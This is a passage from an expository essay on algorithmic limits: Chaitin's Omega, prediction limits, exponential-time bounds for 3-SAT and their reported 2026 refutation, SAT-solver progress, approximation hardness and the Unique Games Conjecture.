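Chaitin proved that a theory with N bits of axioms can determine at most N + c digits of Ω, where c is a constant. Suppose such a theory determined M digits, with M much larger than N. A short routine could search the theory's proofs for those digits, use them to find every halting program of up to M bits, and print the first number that none of these programs prints. But the routine and the axioms together would form a program of fewer than M bits that prints that number, which is a contradiction. In *How to Run Algorithmic Information Theory on a Computer*, Chaitin calculates that c is 7,581 for one particular computer.

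Beyond the constant, each further digit requires one more bit of axioms. These returns don't diminish, and arguably they grow, because each digit makes programs one bit longer solvable, which roughly doubles the number of solvable programs. The axioms are hard to get because reasoning from the old ones can't supply the next digit. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin writes that essentially the only way to get the digits is to add them as axioms. An agent that guessed a digit would be right half the time, and using the digits would take as long as the slowest halting program takes to stop.

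### Predictors

A similar limit applies to learning. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) shows that for every program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones, another program can generate a sequence on which the predictor is wrong every time. The second program runs the predictor on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite of its guess, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that guesses at random does no better than a coin flip against a similar sequence.

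Powerful predictors must therefore be complex. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have about n bits, because otherwise the sequence that contradicts its every prediction would be among those it is supposed to learn. Legg also shows that n bits plus a few multiples of log n are enough. As with Ω, each extra bit gained requires about one extra bit put in. Beyond a certain n, which Legg puts at around 1,000, a formal theory can't prove that any particular predictor is this powerful, although infinitely many are. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

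All of this assumes unlimited data and computing time. Then the hard sequences are unusual, because Legg proves that one simple predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate. But that predictor is far too slow to use. For a predictor fast enough to use, generating a sequence that contradicts its every prediction takes little more than one run of the predictor per symbol. In practice, the theorem matters most when an agent faces an opponent who has a copy of the agent, and much less when the agent is predicting something that doesn't react to its predictions.

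### Almost all programs

These results show that hard cases exist, but they do not show that such cases are common. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that hard cases are extremely rare in one standard model, where the machine starts at the left end of the tape and breaks down without halting if it moves off that end. Their efficient method correctly decides halting for a share of n-state machines that approaches 100 per cent as n grows.

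The method is to run the machine for n steps. A random machine with many states keeps entering states it has not been in before. In each new state it is as likely to move left as right, so its position follows a random walk. A random walk that starts at the end of the tape will, with probability one, eventually step off it. Nearly all machines therefore fall off the tape before they repeat a state.

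Hamkins and Miasnikov call it unsatisfactory that their result depends on the model. Their proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, as it is in the Busy Beaver problem. There they could guarantee an answer for only about 13.5 per cent of machines, the share of large machines whose tables contain no instruction to halt. They also point out that most random strings, read as C++ programs, contain errors and don't run, so "almost all programs" may cover none of the interesting ones. The five-state count is better evidence, because the list leaves out many of these trivial cases and short runs with loop detection still settle 96.7 per cent of the machines on it. But people seldom choose the programs they care about at random. One 25-state machine halts only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, so proving the value of BB(25) means settling a conjecture from 1742.

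### A finite number of questions

One may object that undecidability is about rules for infinitely many cases, while any real agent meets only finitely many, each of which has an answer. Antihydra either halts or doesn't, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer. For any finite list of machines, a program could store all the answers, like the program with the memorised tour.

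The objection is right that a correct list exists, but that doesn't help anyone find it. The answers for the six-state holdouts would fit into about a thousand bits, less than a short paragraph of text, but nobody has them. If ZF is consistent, the correct entry for the 215-state machine is "never halts", but an agent that accepts only what ZF proves can never establish this. The headroom on a finite list consists of the answers an agent hasn't found, and a new method or axiom can reduce it.

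Deadlines weaken the case for this headroom more seriously. An agent that must act within a year seldom needs to know whether a program will ever stop, only whether it will stop within the year. That question is decidable, since running the program for a year answers it, and whether a faster method exists is again a question about time limits. Agents can also act without proof. Anyone who had to bet on Antihydra would bet that it runs forever, and a proof would hardly change the odds. A program that always gives an answer will be wrong about the program designed to do the opposite of what it predicts, but the error may never matter unless someone builds that program and asks about it.

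## How much larger a problem more computing power or a better algorithm can solve

An agent with a deadline can run only a limited number of steps, which limits how large an instance it can solve. If the method's running time is known, a few lines of algebra give the maximum size.

### The size formula

Suppose a method needs about bⁿ steps for an instance of size n, where the base b is a fixed number above 1, and an agent can afford T steps. The largest instance it can solve is the one for which bⁿ = T. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × log b = log T, and therefore

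n = log T / log b.

More computing power raises the budget T, and a better algorithm lowers the base b. Doubling T adds log 2 / log b to the largest solvable n, whether n was 50 or 5,000. Halving log b doubles n, so the same improvement in the algorithm adds more to n when the budget is already large.

For 3-SAT, a method that tries every combination of true-or-false values has b = 2. It can solve problems with about 66 variables in 10²⁰ steps and about 100 in 10³⁰, so ten billion times as much computing power adds only 33 variables. The best methods with a proven bound have b of about 1.307 and can handle about 172 variables in 10²⁰ steps and 258 in 10³⁰. Trying every combination for 172 variables would take about 6 × 10⁵¹ steps, or 6 × 10³¹ times as many as the best methods need.

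The better algorithm also increases the gain from faster hardware. Doubling T adds one variable to the largest solvable problem when b = 2, and about 2.6 when b = 1.307.

The formula leaves out smaller factors. If each combination takes n² steps to process, the 66 variables fall to 54 and the 172 to 135, but their ratio hardly changes. The formula also describes the worst case, and industrial instances are often much easier because solvers can exploit their structure.

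### How the base for 3-SAT fell

A typical condition in 3-SAT is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", where at least one of the three parts has to hold. An algorithm can use such a condition to split the search into three cases: the first part holds; the first fails and the second holds; or the first two fail and the third holds. These cases fix the values of one, two and three variables respectively. The number of cases for n variables is then at most the sum of the numbers for n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3, and this upper bound grows by a factor of about 1.839 with each added variable.

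In 1999 Uwe Schöning published a much faster, simple method. It starts from random values, then repeatedly picks a condition that fails and flips one of its three variables at random. If it hasn't found a solution after 3n flips, it starts again. In a failed condition, at least one of the three variables differs from its value in any given solution, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of moving closer to that solution. Schöning proved that about (4/3)ⁿ restarts are enough.

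The base of 1.307 comes from a method that Ramamohan Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Francis Zane described in 1998. It goes through the variables in random order. If a few conditions together force a variable's value, the method uses that value, and otherwise it guesses. On average it guesses about 38.6 per cent of the variables, so it needs about 2 to the power of 0.386n attempts, or 1.307ⁿ. Timon Hertli proved in 2011 that this bound holds for every 3-SAT instance, and later refinements have left the base at 1.307 to three decimal places.

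| Method for 3-SAT | Base b | Variables with 10²⁰ steps | Variables with 10³⁰ steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Try every combination | 2 | 66 | 100 |
| Split on one condition at a time | 1.839 | 76 | 113 |
| Random flips | 1.333 | 160 | 240 |
| Random order with forced values | 1.307 | 172 | 258 |

The gain from a better algorithm also depends on how the size of an instance is measured. MIT's *6.S078 Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2018), a set of lecture notes, includes a method whose running time depends on t, the number of three-part conditions. The method deletes a random part from each condition and solves what remains with an efficient algorithm for two-part conditions. A given solution still satisfies each shortened condition with probability at least 2/3, so about (3/2)ᵗ attempts are enough. For 100 variables and 100 conditions, that is 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts, compared with 1.3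 × 10³⁰ possible combinations. With 200 conditions on the same variables, it is more than 10³⁵ attempts, so trying every combination would be faster.

### The exponential time hypothesis

If b could get arbitrarily close to 1, the formula would allow n to grow without limit for a fixed number of steps. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, would, if true, rule this out for 3-SAT by setting a lower bound on b that is greater than 1. If the bound were 1.1, for example, 10²⁰ steps could handle at most about 483 variables. Better algorithms could then increase today's 172 variables by a factor of at most 2.8, and any further growth would have to come from hardware.

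A stronger form of the hypothesis concerned k-SAT, in which each condition has k parts. Vyas and Williams (2020) observed in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* that every known approach saved less as k grew. The base was about 1.47 for four-part conditions and 1.57 for five-part ones. This was unavoidable according to the stronger form, which held that for every base below 2, there was some k for which no algorithm could achieve that base.

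Both forms of the hypothesis were shown to be false in October 2026. An Anthropic model found a faster algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, and an OpenAI model found one the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The companies announced their results ten days later. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis or something stronger.

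For every fixed k, the new algorithms solve k-SAT in at most 2 to the power of c × n × log log n / √(log n) steps, where c is a constant that depends on k. This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so log b in the size formula is no longer a constant but shrinks slowly as the instances grow. Solving for n gives roughly

n = (log T) × √(log log T) / (c × log log log T).

Compared with the old formula, this adds a factor that grows without limit but extremely slowly. Once T is large enough, each doubling gains a little more than the doubling before it, although each additional step still gains less than the step before it.

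None of this helps at sizes anyone could use. If c were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, then for 65,536 variables log n would be 16 and log log n would be 4, so the exponent would be exactly n, no better than trying every combination. The new running time would fall below 1.307ⁿ only beyond about 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

The real constants are much worse. Four days after the announcement, Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that the proven bound for general 3-SAT overtakes the best older methods at 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables. Majdoddin reworked the construction with the help of Claude models and reduced the exponent to 8.6 billion. In the easier case where an instance has as many conditions as variables, the crossover fell from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions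 to about 2⁴²⁰. That is a reduction by a factor with about ten thousand digits, but the crossover is still far above any usable size.

Further tuning won't close the gap, and a useful version would need a different kind of construction. Anthropic's algorithm arranges parts of the problem in a grid, rewrites the links between them as a sum of simpler pieces, merges groups and repeats this on the result. Majdoddin proved, using a simplified count of the steps, that no algorithm of this grid type gives an advantage for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

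A variant of the strong form, in which a condition may have any number of parts, has not been disproved. No known method for this variant has a fixed base below 2. Anthropic's algorithm doesn't provide one because the exponent in its bound includes a factor of k², which cancels the saving when the conditions are long enough.

The satisfiability hypothesis, which Harry Hunt and Richard Stearns proposed in 1990, also still stands. They conjectured that no algorithm solves every satisfiability instance of length L in 2 to the power of Lᶜ steps, for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, proved that this is equivalent to the same conjecture for 3-SAT with the number of variables in place of the length. The new algorithms don't contradict it because, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes, they don't reduce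 the exponent by a fixed power of the size.

If the satisfiability hypothesis is true, no algorithm for 3-SAT can make the solvable size grow as a fixed power of log T above the first, such as its square. If the hypothesis is false, there could be an algorithm that needs only 2^√n steps, and 10²⁰ steps would then be enough for about 4,400 variables instead of 172.

### Problems with other formulas

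Some NP-hard problems already have such an algorithm. One is the travelling salesman problem on a flat map, with straight-line distances between the cities. Its best exact algorithms need about b to the power of √n steps for n cities, for some base b, so an agent with T steps can solve the problem for about (log T / log b)² cities.

The difference comes from how many cities it takes to encode a formula. Theorists prove that a problem is hard by translating formulas into instances of it. On a flat map, the connections between variables and conditions need room to run beside and across one another, so a formula of size s can take up about s² cities, and a map of n cities may encode a formula of size only √n. Brunner and colleagues show that under the satisfiability hypothesis no algorithm can improve on the power of √n by a fixed amount. In three dimensions the connections have more room, so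 a formula of size s needs only about s¹·⁵ cities, and the exponent rises from √n to n to the power of two-thirds.

The table compares what happens when T is squared, for example from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ steps.

| Steps needed at size n | Size solvable with T steps | Effect of squaring T |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | the cube root of T | squares the size |
| b to the power of √n | (log T / log b)² | quadruples it |
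| bⁿ | log T / log b | doubles it |
| (n − 1)!/2 | about log T / log log T | less than doubles it |

Trying every tour, an example of the last row, can solve 22 cities in 10²⁰ steps and 36 in 10⁴⁰. The method that builds up from small groups of cities takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps, so it can solve 54 and 119 cities with the same numbers of steps. The second number is more than twice the first because of the smaller factor, n². Thus, even if P ≠ NP, NP-hard problems differ a good deal in how much the size that can be solved grows with computing power.

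The October algorithms help with only some of these problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover and independent set among those that now have algorithms faster than any fixed bⁿ. An independent set is a group of points in a network with no connections between them, so one can check it two points at a time. The algorithms don't help with the other problems because their solutions have to be connected as a whole. The natural way to write that requirement as a satisfiability formula uses about n × log n variables for n points. With that many variables, the exponent in the new running time is about n × √(log n) × log log n, which is more than n, so the saving disappears.

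### Two square-root speed-ups

An algorithm that takes only the square root of the original number of steps halves log b, which doubles the solvable size. Squaring the number of steps available would have the same effect. In 1996 Lov Grover discovered a very general example, a quantum algorithm that finds one suitable item among N possibilities in about √N steps, even if nothing is known about where to look. For 2ⁿ combinations it takes about 2 to the power of n/2 steps, which lowers b from 2 to 1.414 and raises the size solvable with 10²⁰ steps from 66 variables to 133.

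The same technique speeds up repeated random attempts. Applied to the method with base 1.307, it lowers the base to about 1.143 and makes problems with up to 344 variables solvable. The technique helps less with methods that store and reuse partial results. For the travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances, the best known quantum algorithm lowers the base from 2 to about 1.728, which raises the number of cities it can handle by roughly a quarter.

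Grover's gain can't be repeated, because a quantum computer that learns about N possibilities only by testing them needs at least about √N tests. Any further gain would have to use the structure of the problem. Slow quantum steps can also cancel the gain. Suppose an ordinary computer runs ten billion steps in the time a quantum computer needs for one. While the ordinary computer runs 10²⁰ steps, the quantum computer runs 10¹⁰, so both reach 66 variables, and the quantum computer pulls ahead only on longer runs.

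AI found a comparable speed-up in July 2026. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK that effectively halves the strength of its keys. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and experts had reviewed it for two years. A key has 128 bits of strength if the best attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Halving this to 64 bits cuts the number of steps by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, and lets an attacker break a key of twice the nominal strength in the same number of steps as before.

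Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Spending the same amount on running the older attack for longer would have gained almost nothing, so here a new idea helped far more than extra steps. But HAWK's weakness isn't evidence about NP-hard problems in general. HAWK relies on the difficulty of telling how one lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, has been rotated into another, and nobody has shown that this problem is NP-hard.

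### What SAT solvers have gained

The bases in the size formula come from proofs about the worst case. Practical progress is easier to see in competitions between SAT solvers, programs that either find values satisfying a list of conditions or prove that none exist. Until the 1990s the leading complete solvers tried values, worked out their consequences and went back after a contradiction. Modern solvers also work out which values caused the contradiction and add a condition that rules out that combination in the rest of the search.

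Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared twenty years of better solvers with twenty years of better computers. They tested three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, running each on both a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Every solver had 900 seconds for each of the same 200 instances. The table gives the lowest and highest number of instances solved.

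| | Solvers from 1996–2003 | Solvers from 2016–2019 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer from 1999 | 37–73 | 77–106 |
| Computer from 2019 | 71–93 | 188–195 |

On average, the new computer alone added 27 solved instances and the new solvers alone added 41. Together they added 138, about twice the sum of the two. This is roughly what the size formula implies, since with a lower base, each doubling of computing power adds more to the size of problem that can be solved. The individual solvers fit the same pattern. The new computer raised the number of instances solved from 73 to 76 for Grasp, from 1996, and from 77 to 195 for MapleSat, from 2019.

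Several features of the experiment make the exact proportions unreliable. Fichte and colleagues chose instances that old solvers and old hardware had some chance of solving. Developers had often used this collection to tune their solvers, which favours the newer ones. The old solvers ran as 32-bit programs, which can't use most of the new server's memory. Fichte and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other instances or solvers.

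Their trial runs with older instances also show that progress is uneven. Glucose, a solver from 2016, solved almost every instance in a collection from the early 1990s in less than a second. But it couldn't solve the largest versions of one problem about parity (whether a sum is odd or even) within 900 seconds.

The SAT Competition of 2026 gives some evidence about computing power on its own. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group that won the parallel track, gives these results for the winners:

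| Track | Cores | Time limit per instance | Core-seconds | Instances solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 s | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 s | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 s | 160,000 | 301 |

The winner of the cloud track could use 32 times as many core-seconds as the winner of the main track and solved 9 per cent more instances. The winner of the parallel track had already achieved most of that gain. The parallel and cloud winners used the same program, Mallob, and the cloud winner solved one more instance with five times as many core-seconds available.

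This isn't a measurement of T in the size formula. The time limit fell as the number of cores rose, and 800 cores can't do as much in 200 seconds as one core can in 160,000, because some steps have to wait for the results of others and the cores repeat some of each other's work. Mallob was also the only qualified entrant in the cloud track, so nobody knows what a better program could have done with 800 cores. In the parallel track, the runner-up solved 282 instances, 18 fewer than the winner did on the same number of cores, so better software made more difference there than the extra cores did in the cloud.

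AI systems can now write some of the better software. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu et al., 2025) describes SATLUTION, an Nvidia system in which language-model agents started from 2024 solvers, changed the code, tested the result and kept the changes that helped. After 70 such cycles, their best solver solved 347 instances from the 2025 competition, against 334 for that year's human-designed winner. This is about 4 per cent better, in a field where people have competed for decades, but the gains slowed as the cycles went on.

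This slowing is only weak evidence that good ideas were running out. A test has a fixed number of instances, and solvers tend to solve the easier ones first, so a solver could improve at a steady rate while solving fewer additional instances with each version. The same is true of the competition results, where the instances left after 300 may be far harder than the rest. To separate the two explanations, one would need to measure how the largest solvable size changes with each version of a solver, using families of instances that grow in size.

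### Whether better algorithms run out too

If a method needs bⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n, multiplying computing power by b increases the largest n it can solve in a given time by only one. An agent that becomes more intelligent only by running the same method faster will therefore always face diminishing returns to computing power.

No comparable law covers better algorithms. In the size formula, each equal reduction in b adds more variables than the last. With 10²⁰ steps, lowering b from 2 to 1.9 adds about 5 variables, while lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 adds about 230. Returns to insight would diminish only if the difficulty of finding such reductions grew faster than their value.

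That seems to have happened for a while with 3-SAT. Switching from splitting on conditions to random flips more than doubled the number of variables solvable in 10²⁰ steps, from 76 to 160. The next method added 12 variables, and proven worst-case bounds have barely improved at usable sizes since 2011. But the record is too short and irregular to extrapolate. Before October 2026, people might have concluded from the same record that b was close to a lower limit, and many theorists did believe such a limit existed. HAWK had also looked secure until the attack appeared.

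It also isn't clear how many resources such breakthroughs require. The $100,000 for HAWK and the 14 million tokens for 3-SAT cover only successful searches. Without knowing how much computing power went into failed attempts on other problems, one can't calculate the average return on a search for new algorithms. Searching may still be a better use of an additional computer than running an exponential method for longer, which gains so little.

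If the satisfiability hypothesis is true, however, even the best possible algorithms have a limited effect on 3-SAT. Better algorithms can keep multiplying the solvable size, with no constant limit on the total factor, but the size can't grow as (log T)^c for any constant c > 1. An agent with the best possible algorithms would therefore still have to multiply its computing power enormously to solve instances ten times as large.

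## How close to the best answer an efficient method can get

An agent that lacks the computing resources to find the shortest tour may settle for one that is nearly as short. A method's approximation ratio is the value of its answer divided by the best possible value, on the instance where the method does worst. A tour-finding method with a ratio of 1.5 never returns a tour more than 50 per cent longer than the shortest. Where larger values are better, a method with a ratio of 0.9 always achieves at least 90 per cent of the best value.

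An efficient exact method for one NP-complete problem would give one for all the others, but a good approximation may not carry over. Even versions of the travelling salesman problem differ greatly in how well they can be approximated, as Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng (2026) explain in *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP*. If the distances can be any numbers, no efficient method has a fixed ratio unless P = NP. Suppose we want to know whether a round trip on a road network can visit each of n cities once, which is an NP-complete question. We set the distance between two cities to 1 if a road joins them and 1,000n if not. The shortest tour then has length n if such a round trip exists, and is longer than 1,000n otherwise. An efficient method with a ratio of 1,000 could distinguish these cases and so answer the question.

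If a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route, efficient methods can guarantee a tour at most 3/2 times as long as the shortest one. On a flat map, they can get this ratio as close to 1 as anyone likes, but the running time grows as the ratio approaches 1.

### Errors that shrink with more time

In the knapsack problem, each of n items has a weight and a value, and the goal is to pack the greatest total value into a bag with a weight limit. If the values are small whole numbers, an efficient method finds the exact optimum by going through the items and keeping the lightest packing for each total value. Large values make this list too long, so an approximate method first rounds each value down to a multiple of εV/n, where V is the highest value of any item that fits into the bag and ε is the acceptable relative error. Rounding lowers the total value of any packing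 by at most εV, and the best packing is worth at least V, so the relative error is at most ε. Only about n²/ε different totals remain, so going through all n items takes about n³/ε steps.

With T steps, the error is therefore about n³/T, so doubling the steps halves it. For 100 items, a machine that runs a billion steps a second guarantees an error of at most 0.1 per cent after one second and 0.001 per cent after 100 seconds. Returns diminish, as predicted in the reply, but that hardly matters because almost nothing is left to gain. The hard part of knapsack is getting the last digits right. If the values have a hundred digits, this method needs on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ steps to be sure of the exact optimum.

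Improving tours on a flat map takes more computation. In 1996 Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found methods that can bring a tour's length within any chosen fraction ε above zero of the shortest possible. Arora's method divides the map into squares, then repeatedly divides those into smaller squares. The tour may cross each side of a square only a few times, and only at certain evenly spaced points. If the grid is positioned at random, this restriction lengthens the best tour by a fraction of at most about ε on average. The method then finds the best restricted tour by combining solutions for small squares into solutions for larger ones. An improved version takes about n × (log n)^(c/ε) steps, for some constant c.

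Halving ε doubles the exponent, which squares the factor by which the time exceeds n. If the factor is a thousand at an error of 10 per cent, it is a million at 5 per cent and a trillion at 2.5 per cent. This is the curve that fits the reply best. Sándor Kisfaludi-Bak, Jesper Nederlof and Karol Węgrzycki lowered the factor to about 2 to the power of c/ε in 2021, but it still squares when the error halves. They also proved, assuming a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis, that the exponent can't grow more slowly than 1/ε. The refutation that Computational Complexity described in October 2026 removed the basis for that proof, so a faster method may exist.

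### Guarantees that stop

The goal in MAX-3SAT is to choose true-or-false values for variables that satisfy as many three-part conditions as possible. A condition on three different variables fails for only one of their eight combinations of values, so random values satisfy 7/8 of the conditions on average. A program can guarantee at least 7/8 by fixing the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that gives the higher expected number of satisfied conditions if the remaining variables were set at random. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed amount more than 7/8 is NP-hard, even when all the conditions can hold at once.

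Much more time may not help either. Dana Moshkovitz and Ran Raz showed in 2008 that Håstad's result can be proved using formulas only slightly longer than the ones it starts from. If the satisfiability hypothesis is true, guaranteeing even 0.876 therefore takes more than 2 to the power of L⁰·⁹⁹ steps on some instances of length L. Under that hypothesis, increasing the running time from efficient to nearly exponential doesn't improve the guarantee by any fixed amount.

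In the set cover problem, the guarantee gets worse as instances grow. Suppose n villages need a radio signal, each possible mast reaches some of them, and the goal is to reach them all with as few masts as possible. The greedy method always adds the mast that reaches the most villages still without a signal. If k masts could reach every village, then at each stage some mast reaches at least 1/k of the remaining villages, so every village has a signal after about k × ln n masts (ln is the natural logarithm). The greedy method may use up to about 7 times as many masts as necessary for a thousand villages, and 14 times as many for a million. Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved in 2014 that lowering this factor by any fixed percentage is NP-hard.

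With more time, an agent can lower the factor to about ln(n/m) + 1 by stopping the greedy method when m villages remain and covering those with as few masts as possible. The final stage takes on the order of 2ᵐ steps. For a million villages, the factor is 11.8 with m = 20 and 11.1 with m = 40, so going from about a million steps to about a trillion lowers it by only 0.7.

Guarantees are far worse for Clique, the problem of finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. In a network of n people, one person alone counts as a group, which is at most n times too small. David Zuckerman proved in 2006, building on earlier work by Håstad, that it is NP-hard to guarantee a factor of n⁰·⁹⁹, or n to any other fixed power below 1. For any small fixed ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks with a group of about n¹⁻ᵋ people from networks where no group exceeds about nᵋ.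 For a million people and ε = 0.1, these sizes would be about 250,000 and 4.

More steps help a little with clique too. One can divide a network of n people into blocks of m people and search each block completely. At least one block contains m/n or more of the largest group's members, so the best group found is at most n/m times smaller than the largest. In a network of a million people, searching blocks of 40 takes about a trillion steps per block, and the best group found could still be 25,000 times too small.

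| Problem | What an efficient method can guarantee | What additional steps achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | any error above zero | doubling the steps halves the error |
| Tours on a flat map | any error above zero | squaring the factor above n halves the error |
| MAX-3SAT | 7/8 of the conditions | no fixed gain before nearly exponential time, if the satisfiability hypothesis is true |
| Set cover | about ln n times the fewest sets | squaring the steps lowers the factor by about 0.7 |
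| Clique | a group up to nearly n times too small | squaring the steps halves the factor |

### How to prove that a guarantee is impossible

The proof for arbitrary distances works because one missing road can make a tour enormously longer. In MAX-3SAT, every condition counts equally. When an NP-complete question is translated into conditions in the usual way and the answer is "no", the best values may still satisfy all the conditions but one. An approximate method might give the same result for this case as for a "yes". The translation therefore has to create a gap, so that when the answer is "no", a sizeable share of the conditions fail even with the best values.

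The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem supplies this gap. Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved it in 1992, building on work by Arora and Shmuel Safra. It states that one can write the evidence for any yes answer in NP so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the evidence is. The checker always accepts correct evidence. If the true answer is no, it rejects any supposed evidence with probability at least 1/2. Roughly speaking, the evidence uses an error-correcting code, which spreads a single mistake over many places.

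A limit on approximation follows in four steps:

1. Treat each bit of the evidence as a variable. The checker has only polynomially many possible checks, and an efficient program can list them all.
2. Write each check as at most K three-part conditions, with a few extra variables. K is a fixed number because each check reads a fixed number of bits.
3. If the true answer is yes, correct evidence satisfies every condition. If it is no, at least half of the checks fail whatever the values are, and each failed check violates at least one of its conditions, so at least a share 1/(2K) of all the conditions fails.
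4. An efficient method that guaranteed more than 1 − 1/(2K) of the best value would distinguish the two cases, and P would equal NP.

This rules out ratios close to 1, but K is large and the resulting limit is far above 7/8. Håstad found the exact limit with a checker that reads only three bits and tests whether their sum is even or odd. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, his theorem concerns equations of this kind, such as "x + y + z is even". For every δ above zero, it is NP-hard to tell systems where some values satisfy a share 1 − δ of the equations from systems where no values satisfy more than 1/2 + δ. Random values already satisfy half. (The small δ in 1 − δ matters, because if all the equations can hold at once, school algebra finds the solution.)

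The number 7/8 comes from replacing each equation with four three-part conditions, each excluding one of the four combinations of x, y and z, out of eight, that violate the equation. Values that satisfy the equation satisfy all four conditions, and values that violate it satisfy exactly three. In the first kind of system, nearly all the conditions can hold. In the second kind, all the conditions hold for about half of the equations and three-quarters hold for the other half, so the total fraction is about 1/2 + 3/8 = 7/8.

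### Cutting a network in two

MAX-CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. Assigning each point by coin toss puts half of the connections between the groups on average. For decades, no known efficient method had a guarantee better than 1/2 by any fixed amount. Michel Goemans and David Williamson published the first one in 1994.

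The method first solves an easier problem. It gives each point an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, instead of putting the point in one of two groups. Each connection between two points scores (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between their arrows. The score is 0 if the arrows point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Semidefinite programming, an efficient kind of optimisation, finds arrows with essentially the highest total score. Any division of the network into two groups can be represented by arrows along one line, with the two groups pointing in opposite directions, so the highest total score is at least as large as the best cut.

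The method then cuts the space in half with a random plane through the origin, and the arrows on each side form one group. The plane separates two arrows at an angle θ with probability θ/180°. The ratio of this probability to the connection's score is lowest at about 133.6°, where it is 0.742/0.845, or 0.878. The expected cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the total score, and so at least 0.878 times the best cut.

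For example, when five points are connected in a ring, the best cut contains four of the five connections. The best arrows put neighbours 144° apart, for a total score of 4.52. The random plane then separates each pair of neighbours with probability 0.8, so it cuts four connections on average. This is the best possible result, although the general guarantee is only 3.5.

An efficient translation of Håstad's equations into networks showed that, for MAX-CUT, guaranteeing more than 16/17 (about 0.941) of the best cut is NP-hard. Nobody knew whether an efficient method could guarantee a fraction between 0.878 and 0.941, and for two decades the best evidence against such a method was a conjecture.

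### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. In a unique game, each point of a network must get one of R labels, and each connection has a rule that pairs the labels at its two ends, so that either label determines the other. If all the rules can hold together, suitable labels are easy to find, because one can try each label at one point and follow the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard when a few violations are unavoidable. For any small ε and δ, there would be a number of labels R for which it is NP-hard to tell games where a share 1 − ε of the rules can hold from games where at most δ can. With ε and δ both at 1 per cent, an efficient method couldn't tell games where 99 per cent of the rules can hold from games where at most 1 per cent can.

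In 2004 Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell connected this with MAX-CUT. They replaced each point of the game with a block of 2ᴿ points, one for each string of R bits, and mainly connected strings that differ in about 84.5 per cent of their bits. Dividing a block by the seventh bit of each string cuts 84.5 per cent of these connections and represents label 7. Dividing it by whether most of a string's bits are 1 cuts only 74.2 per cent and represents no label. A year later Mossel, O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved that, for large R, no division cuts noticeably more connections than this majority rule unless a single bit strongly influences it.

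The rules of a unique game only reorder the labels, so they become reorderings of the bits, and the connections can run between neighbouring blocks. If nearly all the rules can hold, a cut of about 84.5 per cent exists, and if almost none can, no cut gets much above 74.2 per cent. The ratio of the second figure to the first is again 0.878. The conjecture therefore implied that Goemans and Williamson's ratio is the best any efficient method can achieve, if P ≠ NP. Many theorists doubted the conjecture, however, so the optimality of 0.878 was also in doubt.

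### What was settled in autumn 2026

On 11 September 2026, Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, began to hear rumours that OpenAI had proved it, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Three days later, Minzer and two doctoral students, Fei and Wang, posted a 95-page paper, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026). In a 4-to-1 game, the label at one end of a connection still determines the label at the other, but four labels can lead to the same one. The paper shows that such games are hard even if all the rules can hold at once. One consequence, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), is that finding a valid colouring of a network that can be coloured with three colours is NP-hard even when a thousand colours, or any other fixed number,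 are allowed.

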